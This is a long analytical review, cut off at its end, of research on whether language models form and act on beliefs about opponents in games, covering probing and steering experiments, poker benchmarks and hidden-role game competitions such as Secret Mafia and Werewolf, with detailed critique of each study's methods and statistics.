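These models had an easier task than a player has. Language models are first trained to predict the next token, and these had thousands of letters of evidence and no payoffs to weigh. The team had also picked programs that the models could predict well.

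### Three games for three open models

Sobotka and colleagues ran their tests on models that had to choose a move and answer in one line. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B.

In the repeated games, each player chooses A or B, and the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer from up to 30 past rounds. The poker game is the three-player, 20-card version of Kuhn poker, with up to three rounds of betting. The Chameleon is a party game with four players, three of whom know a secret word from a list of 16. Each player says one related word, and then they vote on who doesn't know the secret word.

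The probes were more accurate than the models' own verbal reports on the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. They were not more accurate on the fifth target, the secret word. The team could not train an ordinary probe for it and used a cruder method that compared activations with the model's stored representation of each word.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models encode more information than they report. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes. A probe for the opponent's card learns from more than a thousand hands how these particular players bet with high and low cards, while the model sees only the hand it is asked about. A fairer comparison would first apply a simple correction for consistent errors to the model's verbal reports, fitted to the same training hands.

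### Adding steps to the inference

The researchers then described two possible types of opponent in the prompt and made it harder to tell which one the model was facing. In the one-step version, the types differ in how often they play A (28% for the first and 63% for the second in one sample prompt). In the two-step version, each type has one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gives only a payoff table for each type, so the model has to work out the equilibrium strategy each table implies.

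With the two larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the one-step version and less than 65% in the two-step version. In the three-step version they stayed at that level or fell further, sometimes almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The models' verbal reports also got worse. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the problem was not simply that linear probes couldn't read the information.

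Some of the decline may come from weaker evidence rather than worse reasoning. After 15 rounds, a perfect Bayesian reasoner would identify the opponent's type about 92% of the time in the one-step sample prompt. It would do so only about 78% of the time in the three-step sample, where the two payoff tables imply that the opponent plays A 50.5% or 70% of the time. In the two-step sample, however, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in only 5%, so a few red rounds are enough to identify the type. Weak evidence therefore can't explain the drop from one step to two.

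The sample prompts also cast doubt on a result mentioned earlier, that the larger models chose the best response most often in the three-step version (94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen3). In a game where one side wins what the other loses, an opponent who mixes moves according to the equilibrium makes the player's own moves equally good. With the first payoff table in the sample, the model earns an average of 6.37 points whether it plays A or B. Either move is a best response, so the models may have reached these high rates without choosing well. Sobotka and colleagues' explanation, that the models chose directly from past moves and payoffs, may be unnecessary.

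### Whether beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires

New evidence should change a belief by the amount Bayes' rule gives. In the one-step sample, suppose the model initially assigns each of the two types a probability of 50%. If the opponent plays A, which the second type does more often, the probability of the first type should fall to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.63), or 31%.

To check this across many games, the researchers compare two numbers for each round. The observed update is the change in the log-odds of the two types according to the probe or the verbal report:

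observed update = ln[*b*ₜ(1)/*b*ₜ(2)] − ln[*b*ₜ₋₁(1)/*b*ₜ₋₁(2)]

Here *b*ₜ(1) is the probability of the first type after round *t*. The expected update depends only on how likely each type was to make the move that the opponent just made:

expected update = ln[π₁(*a*)/π₂(*a*)]

where π₁(*a*) is the first type's probability of playing that move. In the example, it is ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81. The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over all the games in a given round.

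Correlation doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. If the belief fell only to 40%, the observed update would be −0.41, half what it should be, and a model that always updated by half could still have a perfect correlation. So the researchers also report the slope of the line relating observed updates to correct ones, which is 1 when the updates are the right size.

The internal beliefs updated well at first. For Llama in the repeated games, the slope was close to 1 in early rounds, and the coefficient was much higher than for verbal reports. By round 10, however, the internal coefficient had fallen to less than half its starting value. In poker and The Chameleon, it fell that far in only three turns. The slope also fell, so new evidence changed the beliefs less and less.

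The researchers describe this as a drift away from Bayesian updating, but it could have a simpler cause. Bayes' rule gives each new move the same weight in log-odds, however long the game has lasted. But if the activations contain a running average of the opponent's moves, the tenth move changes that average much less than the second did. A probe reading the average would show shrinking updates even if the average was accurate. A test could check whether the probe's readings follow the Bayesian belief or the running average more closely.

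A belief could be highly coherent but inaccurate. A model that started out nearly certain of the wrong type could update perfectly for several rounds and still be wrong.

### Steering the move

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use these beliefs by steering them. They added the probe's weights to the activations, scaled by a factor they chose on separate games, to suggest that the opponent had a different strategy. They then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it played when the opponent really had that strategy. Steering that had no effect would pass this test about half the time.

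In the repeated games, steering succeeded in around 70% of trials. In poker, where steering pushed models towards believing the opponent held a stronger card, gpt-oss stayed around 50%. All the models were near chance in The Chameleon, but this is weak evidence because the steering vector came from the same crude method that had failed to read the secret word.

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the beliefs have a causal but weak influence on moves. The weakness may come partly from their method, which adds a probe's weights to the activations. Those weights help the probe tell beliefs apart, partly by cancelling unrelated variation, so adding them may not imitate a real change of belief. Balcells and colleagues instead estimated how the activations change when the belief changes, shifted them in that direction, and got much stronger effects. Using their method in the repeated games would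 show whether the choice of vector explains the difference.

### Best responses to the decoded belief

Without any steering, a best response to the decoded belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 repeated games. This held for all three models.

The size of the gap is more informative than its frequency. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and playing perfectly. In a game with two moves, a player would do equally well by choosing the better move about 67% of the time. Best responses to the decoded belief captured 96.2% of the improvement still available to Llama.

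The 95% figure exaggerates the problem because it compares a definite move with the model's probabilities of choosing each move. If Llama chooses the better move 99% of the time, always choosing it would still earn slightly more, so the game counts as one in which the decoded belief did better. The researchers report that their conclusion also holds when they use only the model's most likely move. But the share of games with a gain must be lower by that measure, because games in which the most likely move is already the best response no longer count.

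Many of these games also don't need an opponent model. When all the payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all games have one move that is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points where A would earn 4.2 or 4.4. In these games, the same move is the best response to any belief, and a model that misses it has misread the payoff table. At least 45 of the 95 percentage points must come from such games.

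Even in the remaining games, the decoded belief is about how often the opponent plays each move, the one target that the raw-information probe predicted almost as well. A player who counted the opponent's past moves and chose the best reply would probably have earned nearly as much as one who used the probe. The result therefore firmly shows that the models had enough information to choose better moves, but it is much weaker evidence that they had formed a belief about the opponent and failed to act on it.

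The steering result has a related weakness. If the steered games had the same mix of payoffs, changing the opponent's strategy should not change the best move in half of them. A 70% success rate could then be an average of 90% in the games where the opponent's strategy matters and 50% in the others, so the model's beliefs may influence its moves more strongly than the 70% suggests.

### A bias towards one letter

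Some of the models' poor play was unrelated to their opponents. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 90% when that move was called A, but usually a much lower probability when it was called B. When the researchers swapped the order of the two moves, the preference followed the letter A rather than the position.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias. It also changed the models' choices considerably, so they were more sensitive to a written belief than to the same belief in their activations. But it did not reliably raise their payoffs in any game. In the hide-and-seek experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.4 chose far better when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs. The two results don't conflict, because GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model and the true beliefs were more accurate than a probe's estimate.

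Two further checks support the view that the information reaches the point of decision. Sobotka and colleagues measured how much the activations shorten a message listing the opponents' types, with a penalty for every example the probe needs to learn from. At the best layer, the message was 1.85 times shorter for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss. They also trained probes at different depths and found that, in Llama, the opponent's type became readable quite suddenly around layer 30, while the model's next move became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order is consistent with the belief influencing the choice, but doesn't prove that it does.

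### Frontier and thinking models

Researchers cannot probe or steer closed models, so Sobotka and colleagues could test them only through their verbal reports and moves. They tested GPT-5.4 mini without written reasoning, and let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason before answering.

GPT-5.4 mini's reports were about as accurate as those of the best open model, and they became less accurate as the inference needed more steps. The two thinking models were much more accurate in almost every test. They did better with two steps than with one, plausibly because red and blue rounds give a careful reasoner two chances to tell the types apart. Their updates also became less Bayesian as the games went on, but more slowly than the other models' updates did.

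GPT-5.4 mini also showed the letter bias, but in favour of B. The bias mostly vanished in the thinking models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning stated what it expected the opponent to do before it chose, as in social chain-of-thought.

The researchers compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. A best response to the model's stated belief would have earned more than its actual play in 8.5% of games with two moves and 28.1% of games with three.

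Part of the increase may come from the mix of games. When payoffs are random, one move is best whatever the opponent does in half of two-move games but only a ninth of three-move games. If GPT-5.4 mini lost points only in games where the best move depended on the opponent's, its failure rate in those games rose from 17% to about 32%, which is a smaller increase than in its failure rate across all games.

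None of these payoff comparisons includes a thinking model, so they can't show whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts on its more accurate beliefs. Testing this requires only the model's stated beliefs, its moves and games in which the best move depends on the opponent, so it can be done without access to activations.

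## What poker results show

Frontier models have played far more hands of full-size poker than of the 20-card version that Sobotka and colleagues studied with probes. The usual game is heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in three stages, and the players bet before the first stage and after each one.

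### What a player has to infer

A player who knows her own two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. Poker players call the hands an opponent might hold his *range*, and a belief gives each hand a probability. Every bet he makes should change that belief by an amount that depends on his habits.

Betting habits differ a lot, even between language models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models re-raised after their opponent opened with a raise. Gemini 3 Pro did so 6% of the time and Grok 4 did so 57%. A re-raise from Gemini 3 Pro probably meant a very strong hand, while one from Grok 4 could mean almost any hand. A player who treated their re-raises alike would call Gemini 3 Pro too often or fold to Grok 4 too often.

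A player can estimate a typical opponent's range from general knowledge of poker. To learn what is unusual about a particular opponent, she needs a record of his play.

The standard measure of results is *big blinds per hundred hands*. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand, and the small blind is half as much. With blinds of 50 and 100 chips, a player who loses 1,600 chips over 100 hands scores −16. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand, or 75 per hundred, if the opponent never folds first. Strong professionals win about 5 per hundred.

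Good luck can hide bad play for thousands of hands, so some researchers use a method called AIVAT. It estimates how much each chance event helped or hurt a player and subtracts that amount from the player's results without biasing the average.

### Playing a near-equilibrium opponent

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each of 14 language models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that learned to approximate a Nash equilibrium by playing against itself. The scores below are adjusted for luck.

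| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random moves | −284.9 |

The top three scores are too close to rank. GPT-4, from 2023, would have lost less than half as much if it had folded every hand. GPT-5.4 Mini, a much newer model that had to answer without reasoning, would also have lost less by folding every hand.

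*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested two newer models against the same program. GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −17.0. The best language model's losses had fallen by 90% in about three years. GPT-5.5 also lost less than Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018, and lost 19.4 per hundred hands to GTO Wizard AI over 150,000 hands. This comparison is indirect, because Slumbot played its match in 2022 and GTO Wizard AI may have improved since. The two language models' scores date from May 2026, and more recent models probably play better.

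These results are strong evidence of progress at poker but weak evidence about opponent modelling. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, and its strategy is so close to equilibrium that it has few exploitable weaknesses. The benchmark also treats each hand as independent and resets both players' chips before each one. A model still has to estimate the program's range from its bets, but it can do that with general knowledge of good poker.

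A fixed opponent also lets some mistakes go unpunished. When GTO Wizard AI opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have saved money by folding to those re-raises. GTO Wizard AI doesn't track such patterns, so, as Provost and colleagues point out, their test catches moves that lose money against a perfect opponent but not good moves made too often or too rarely. They want to add opponent modelling to the program so that it can punish both.

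They also suggest that the models don't consider the opponent's range when they decide, partly because the models tend to make the same move every time they hold the same cards. But this tendency doesn't show that, because against an opponent who never adapts, even a player with a perfect estimate of the range has no reason to vary its moves.

Some of the losses happen simply because the models misread their own cards. GPT-5.3 did this in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. In a hand that Li and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours on the table, but described its cards as a worthless king and queen. Such errors lower a model's score even if it reads its opponent well.

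### Missing knowledge or missing inference

Li and colleagues argue that language models already know a great deal about poker but often apply the wrong principle to a given hand. They built PokerSkill to try to fix this without further training. Before each decision, a conventional program classifies the model's hand strength (one of 23 classes), the shared cards on the table and the betting pattern so far (one of about 60). It then gives the model relevant advice written by expert players and a short list of reasonable moves.

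All the players in this table faced GTO Wizard AI. The scores are again in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | On its own | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | – | −13.2 |

The gains for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are a little over twice their standard errors, so they are probably real. The gain for Claude Opus 4.7 is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

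In the last row, a program took the first move on PokerSkill's list. It lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did without help. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill clearly did better than this rules-only program, so the model added something. The evidence that the two Claude models added anything to the rules is much weaker. A smarter way of choosing from the list might also have improved the rules-only score.

PokerSkill does some of the inference for the model and prevents it from misreading its cards, so the results don't establish that the models lacked poker knowledge or, as Li and colleagues suggest, that they had the knowledge and failed to use it. For example, if the opponent has called two bets and then checks after the last shared card appears, PokerSkill's advice is that he probably doesn't have a very strong hand, because he would have raised earlier with one. Without that advice, the model would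 have to reach this conclusion about his range itself.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the expert rules and the model's judgment. A follow-up could supply one kind of help at a time: a correct reading of the cards, general advice that doesn't mention the opponent, or only the conclusion about the opponent's range. If the conclusion about the range produced most of the gain, poor inference would be the main problem, as it was for GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek.

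Even then, the experiment would not test whether a model can learn an opponent's habits. PokerSkill gives the same advice about a betting pattern for every opponent, and Li and colleagues started a new conversation for each hand.

### Reasoning and moves that disagree

Suspicion-Agent, from 2023, was an early attempt to have a language model reason about its opponent's mind in poker. It used theory-of-mind prompts with GPT-4 in Leduc hold'em, a game with a six-card deck, one private card per player and one shared card. According to Dai and colleagues, it beat programs that had learned by trial and error but did not beat one that approximated an equilibrium.

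Dai and colleagues tested eight newer language models in Leduc hold'em and in limit hold'em, a version of Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Each model played 100 games against each of four programs, playing each of 50 deals from both seats. In Leduc hold'em, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two programs that had learned by trial and error, but lost 24 to the near-equilibrium program. Dai and colleagues take results like these to mean that large models can exploit flawed opponents. But 100 games is a small sample, and a sound general strategy would also beat weak opponents.

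Dai and colleagues also looked at how the models explained their moves. In one hand, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, reasoned that its three and ten were weak and that it should fold, but then raised. They call this a "knowing–doing gap". To measure it, they had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 written explanations from each of five models on three questions, giving 0 to 2 points for each question. The table shows the scores for four of the models in Leduc hold'em.

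| Model | Is the reasoning principled? | Are the facts right? | Does the move match the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 |

In limit hold'em, scores for consistency between a model's reasoning and its move ranged from 1.60 to 1.88. No model was perfectly consistent, but in both games every model scored higher on consistency than on either of the other questions. The models mostly acted on their reasoning, and the bigger problem was that the reasoning was often wrong.

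The scores are rough because they come from only twenty explanations and the judge was one of the models under test. A high score is also not evidence that a model uses an opponent model, since a move can perfectly match an explanation that never mentions the opponent.

Dai and colleagues first trained a model on expert explanations and rewarded good moves, which made its reasoning sound more professional but did not make its play competitive. They then built ToolPoker, which trains a model to query a poker solver for the equilibrium move, the chance of winning and the likely hand ranges. This improved both its play and its explanations. Like PokerSkill, ToolPoker gives the model much of the information that it should have to work out itself in a test of opponent modelling.

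### Notes about opponents

Lin and Hou (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Readable Minds*, that agents develop something like a theory of mind through play, but only if they have a memory. They had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, play Texas Hold'em against each other in sessions of 100 hands. They varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes from hand to hand and whether their instructions included poker advice, and ran each of the four combinations five times.

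Theory of mind was scored on a scale from 0 to 5. An agent at level 0 says nothing about a particular opponent. At level 2 it describes a trait, such as "aggressive player", and at level 3 it predicts what the opponent will do in some situation. At level 5 it reasons about what the opponent thinks of the agent.

| Condition | Highest level reached | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model | Opening decisions that matched a cautious strategy chart |
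|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and poker advice | 3.0 | 18.2% | 67% |
| Memory only | 2.8 | 11.6% | 68% |
| Poker advice only | 0 | 0% | 79% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 78% |

The scoring method guarantees the separation in the second column. Lin and Hou scored only the agents' saved notes. The agents without memory had instructions not to create or open any files, so they had no notes to score. Lin and Hou scored 2,950 sets of notes, close to the 3,000 that the ten sessions with memory alone would produce (three agents playing 100 hands per session). An agent without memory could have reasoned well about its opponents in every hand and still scored 0.

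The reported significance (p = 0.008) adds nothing to this, because it is the smallest p-value this test can produce with five runs in each group. The zeros for bluffing probably have the same cause. A bluff counted as based on an opponent model only if the agent's model predicted that the opponent would fold, and the agents without memory had nowhere to record such a model.

Lin and Hou recognise part of the problem, noting that one group was allowed to write and the other was forbidden to. They suggest adding a condition in which agents reflect on their opponents but cannot keep what they write. They also argue that the agents without memory saw the same game information but "did not develop any opponent models". The scores can't show this, because they don't measure whether those agents modelled anyone.

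The instructions also undermine the claim that the opponent models arose without prompting, because agents without poker advice were still instructed to play poker and track opponents. Agents with neither memory nor advice were therefore supposed to track their opponents without writing anything down.

#### Did the notes change how the agents played?

The last column is better evidence because it is based on the agents' moves rather than their notes. Agents with memory followed the cautious chart less often. Lin and Hou interpret this as deliberately departing from optimal play to exploit particular opponents. But as they acknowledge, the chart isn't optimal for three players. Following it means playing at most the best 25% of hands, while good players in a three-player game enter 45% to 55% of pots. Agents in all four conditions entered about 35%. The memory evidently changed which hands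 they played, but a player can depart from a poor chart for many reasons unrelated to the opponent.

Two other comparisons bear more directly on whether agents use their opponent models. Agents with memory varied how often they raised from one opponent to another more than agents without memory did, but the true difference could be zero (effect size 0.61, 95% interval −0.29 to 1.51). Lin and Hou also compared agents' play before and after they first wrote down a description of an opponent, in 43 cases. Their play changed about twice as much as the play of agents without memory did around arbitrary points in the session.

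Timing may partly explain that second result. Agents usually wrote their first descriptions within the first seven hands, so the "before" figure often comes from very few hands and is noisy, which makes any later change look larger. If the arbitrary points came later in the session on average, this noise would exaggerate the difference.

#### Were the notes accurate?

Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions of opponents against how those opponents played, and 31 of them (55.4%) were right about the direction, for example that a player was more aggressive than the others. Chance would give 50%, and with so few descriptions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 68%. The agents did use stronger language about opponents whose play was further from the average (a correlation of 0.36), so they may have noticed which opponents were unusual without reliably knowing in what way.

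This low accuracy may reflect how little there was to discover about the players, rather than a failure of the agents. Every player was a copy of the same model, so any differences in style came from random variation, their own notes and the cards they were dealt. An agent that wrote "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn" may have been finding a pattern in chance. A test of whether models can learn about opponents needs opponents whose styles reliably differ.

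*Readable Minds* shows that when Claude Sonnet 4 can keep notes, it writes fluent and increasingly elaborate descriptions of its opponents and plays differently. The fairest way to extend this work would be to use programmed opponents whose true rates are known, ask every agent the same question at set points in the game, such as how likely a particular opponent is to fold to a raise, and score the answers against those rates. This would give agents with and without memory the same test.

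### Memory and adaptation in tournaments

Singla and colleagues' *Poker Arena* includes a more direct test of memory. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten sessions with notes from an earlier tournament and ten without. Each session was ten hands long, and both sets of sessions used the same sequence of cards.

| Model | Chips per session, condition A | Chips per session, condition B |
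|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 |

According to the main text, agents started with notes in condition A and without them in condition B, and this memory helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi K2. But the appendix's captions and description of the procedure put the memory in condition B, which would reverse the conclusion for every model. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the results can't show whether memory helped or hurt any of the models.

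None of the differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few hands. In *Game Arena*, GPT-5.2's winnings had a margin of error of about 7 big blinds per hundred after 180,000 hands. Scaled to the 100 hands each model played per condition here, that margin would be roughly 300. Large samples are expensive; for example, GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI cost $1,915.

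At every decision in *Poker Arena*, the prompt listed how often each opponent had entered pots and raised during the session, and how aggressively each had bet. A model without notes also saw this summary, so the experiment could only have measured what the notes added to it.

One hand in *Poker Arena* shows what successful use would look like. Claude had written that Grok 4 tended to fold to a large re-raise after raising. Holding an ace and a queen of the same suit, Claude cited this note and re-raised, and Grok 4 folded. But the researchers picked this hand as an illustration from more than a thousand, and those cards are strong enough that some players would re-raise with them against anyone.

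#### What Google's poker event measured

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, added poker to their Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the models would have to infer their opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles. The design is better suited to testing these abilities than that of any other large poker test of language models. Ten models played each other in matches of 100 hands, with 20,000 hands for each pair. The prompt contained the full record of the match so far and instructed the models to play equilibrium poker by default and depart from it when they saw a weakness to exploit.

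Both players' private cards became visible after every hand, even if someone had folded. This made an opponent's habits much easier to learn, since a model could count how often its opponent bluffed. The organisers also dealt each sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per hundred, and was the only model with a winning record against every other. GPT-5 mini came last at −94.9. Three of the models had also played GTO Wizard AI, with very different results.

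| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI | Against nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 did about as badly against the near-equilibrium program as a player who folds every hand, yet it came third in Game Arena. Besides facing different opponents, players in Game Arena started each hand with half as many chips and could read the record of earlier hands. The contrast still supports the view that doing well against an equilibrium player and profiting from flawed ones are different skills.

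Grok 4's profits don't show that it modelled its opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so its total profit came from large wins against weak players. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its success mainly to its very frequent re-raising, which exploited those players. A model that re-raised just as often against everybody would have earned the same profits without learning anything about its opponents.

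The published analysis covers winnings and opening style, but doesn't test whether any model's play changed during a match. Others could check this, because the team released every hand along with the models' written reasoning. If a model was learning its opponent's habits, it should play differently in the last 20 hands of a match than in the first 20, and the change should depend on the opponent. Winnings are a poor measure of this learning because the opponent may also be learning, and if both adapt equally well, their gains would cancel out. A better test would be for the organisers to hide the record in half the matches.

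### What a poker study would need

To show that a model uses an opponent model in poker, researchers first need opponents whose weaknesses call for different moves. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, describes a system in which language models write programs that play poker. The best of these programs for repeated Leduc hold'em kept an estimate of how often its opponent folded and used it to calculate whether to raise.

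The calculation is easiest to see for a pure bluff, with a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls. If *f* is the probability that the opponent folds,

value of bluffing = *f* × (chips in the pot) − (1 − *f*) × (size of the bluff)

With 6 chips in the pot, a 4-chip bluff is profitable on average if the opponent folds more than 40% of the time. It earns 6 chips against an opponent who always folds and loses 4 against one who always calls. The program learned to bluff constantly against the opponent who always folds and to raise only with strong hands against the one who always calls. Anyone can read its code and see that it uses its estimate of the opponent to make decisions, which is hard to establish for a language model.

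A model could react to opponents who always fold or always call without much thought because their play is so extreme. A good test would also include subtler opponents who look alike on the surface, with enough repeated hands for their habits to show. An agent that learns about its opponents should earn more from flawed opponents than an equilibrium player does. In an honours thesis, Li (2026) found this pattern with CEO-Poker, an agent that estimates its opponent's tendencies and shifts between safe and exploitative play. CEO-Poker lost to Slumbot but won much more than Slumbot did from opponents who were far from equilibrium. Murgoci and colleagues found a similar advantage for their trained network, which also remained competitive against equilibrium strategies.

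Profit alone doesn't show that a model is adapting to its opponent, because some of it can come from a general strategy that beats weak players. The most informative test would change only the opponent's history. A tester could record 100 hands against an opponent who bluffs often and 100 against one who rarely does, then give a language model the same new hand after each record, with the same cards and bets. A model that uses the record should call more often after reading about the frequent bluffer, while one that calls everybody, or plays more aggressively as any session goes on, would play the same way after both.

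With programmed opponents, the tester also knows the probability of each of their actions and can score each decision by its expected value instead of by the chips it won. This removes the luck of the cards, so a few hundred decisions could show an effect that would take tens of thousands of hands to see in the winnings. None of the poker studies of language models described here made this comparison.

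## What hidden-role and team games show

Poker players reveal what they hold only through their bets. In hidden-role games such as Mafia and Werewolf, players also talk, and some have good reason to lie. In team games such as Codenames, a player instead has to work out what an honest partner means.

### What each game hides

In Secret Mafia, six players receive secret roles. The two mafia know each other, while the doctor, the detective and two ordinary villagers know only their own roles. At night the mafia choose a victim, and during the day everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers' side wins by eliminating both mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players. Werewolf has nearly the same rules, with a seer in place of the detective.

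In Mafia, a player's role is private information. A villager has to compare how likely each player's statements and votes would be if that player were mafia with how likely they would be if not. This is the same calculation as for a poker bet, except that a player can make a false statement without staking anything. The mafia already know who is on which side, so they need a higher-order belief about whom the villagers suspect.

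In Codenames, two teams of two look at a board of 25 words. A key card shows which words belong to each team and which word, the assassin, loses the game for the team that guesses it. Only each team's spymaster sees the key. The spymaster gives a one-word clue and a number, and the partner guesses. In one game the clue "metal 3" led the partner to "brass" and "plant", both correct. The spymaster has to predict what a clue will suggest to someone who can't see the key, and the partner has to infer which words the spymaster had in mind.

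Colonel Blotto has no private information in this sense. In each of nine rounds, two players simultaneously divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever commits more units to a field wins it. The opponent's current allocation is a hidden move, so the task is to predict it from earlier rounds, as in rock, paper, scissors. A player who expects 7, 7 and 6 can win two fields with 8, 8 and 4.

### Winning because others break the rules

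The MindGames Arena competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference used these three games and a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games in two stages. The organisers' analysis, *MINDGAMES* (2026), counts the games that included an invalid move.

| Game | Games with an error, first stage | Games with an error, final stage | Result of an invalid move |
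|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 16.5% | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
| Codenames | 85.4% | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 77.9% | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | The program replaces the move with "cooperate" |

In Secret Mafia, an agent could rise in the ranking just by surviving other agents' mistakes. Suppose the mafia kill a villager on the first night, which leaves two mafia and three others. If one of those three twice sends a vote that the program can't read, the program removes that player. The sides are then equal, and the mafia win without deceiving anybody. TrueSkill, the competition's rating system, counts this like any other win.

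Over many games, errors separate the win rates of agents that may be equally good at reading others. Suppose two agents would each win half their games if nobody made errors. One always votes correctly, and the other breaks down in a third of its games and loses them. The second agent's win rate falls to 33%, and the first wins more often against such opponents.

In the competition's division for small open models, an agent much like the second one won 13.6% of its 132 final-stage games and made errors in 111. The division's top agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but another player made an error in 129 of those games. Secret Mafia games that ended early because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with an expected 8 to 12, which left little time for deduction.

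The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects this error survival. Error survival explains the bottom of the ranking better than the top. Among the division's four best agents, other players' fatal errors ended between 43% and 48% of each agent's games, yet the agents' win rates ranged from 46.2% to 73.1%. The third-placed agent made no errors and still lost more than half its games. Something else must separate these agents, possibly including skill at reading other players.

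The same problem appears in Colonel Blotto, which the organisers consider fairly clean. The fourth-placed small agent won 73 of its 183 games (39.9%), but 71 of those wins came from opponents' forfeits, so it won only about two of the 112 games in which both sides made valid moves. It ranked above an agent that had forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

Win rates in Secret Mafia also combine two very different tasks, because villagers have to infer the roles and the mafia don't. As the RLGaming team improved one of its agents in stages, the agent's win rate on the villagers' side rose from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. The villagers' win rate is therefore better evidence of opponent modelling.

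Another entry, built on GPT-5-mini, used one agent to estimate every player's role and another to choose actions based on those estimates. It won 70% of its games, compared with 15% for a single agent with a minimal prompt. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 games per version, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the role estimates from that of longer reasoning. Adding such a step can also hurt. When RLGaming gave a small model a memory-and-deduction layer, the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%, and it rose to 45% only after training on a stronger model's games.

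### Google's Werewolf rating

Google's Game Arena reduces invalid moves. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, its Werewolf program accepts imperfectly formatted answers and retries failed requests. At each turn, a model returns reasoning that the other players never see, along with a public message, vote or night action. The prompt instructs the model to aim for its team's victory rather than its own survival.

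The leaderboard uses an "equilibrium rating". Kelly doesn't give the formula, but *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method of this type. It treats the evaluation as a game in which players choose which models to use, and finds an equilibrium of that game. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by choosing it against the equilibrium. The method is designed so that adding near-copies of a model to the pool doesn't change the ratings, whereas many similar weak opponents can inflate an average win rate.

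Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the leaderboard in January 2026. Kelly writes that they could spot inconsistencies between what a player claimed and how that player voted, and use them to build a consensus. That would count as using an opponent model, but the rating doesn't measure it separately. A model could also earn a high rating by lying well as a werewolf, who knows which players are on each side from the start, or by speaking persuasively as a villager with only average judgment. Separate ratings for the two sides would help, as would a record of whom each model privately suspected when it voted.

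### How often suspicion and action agree

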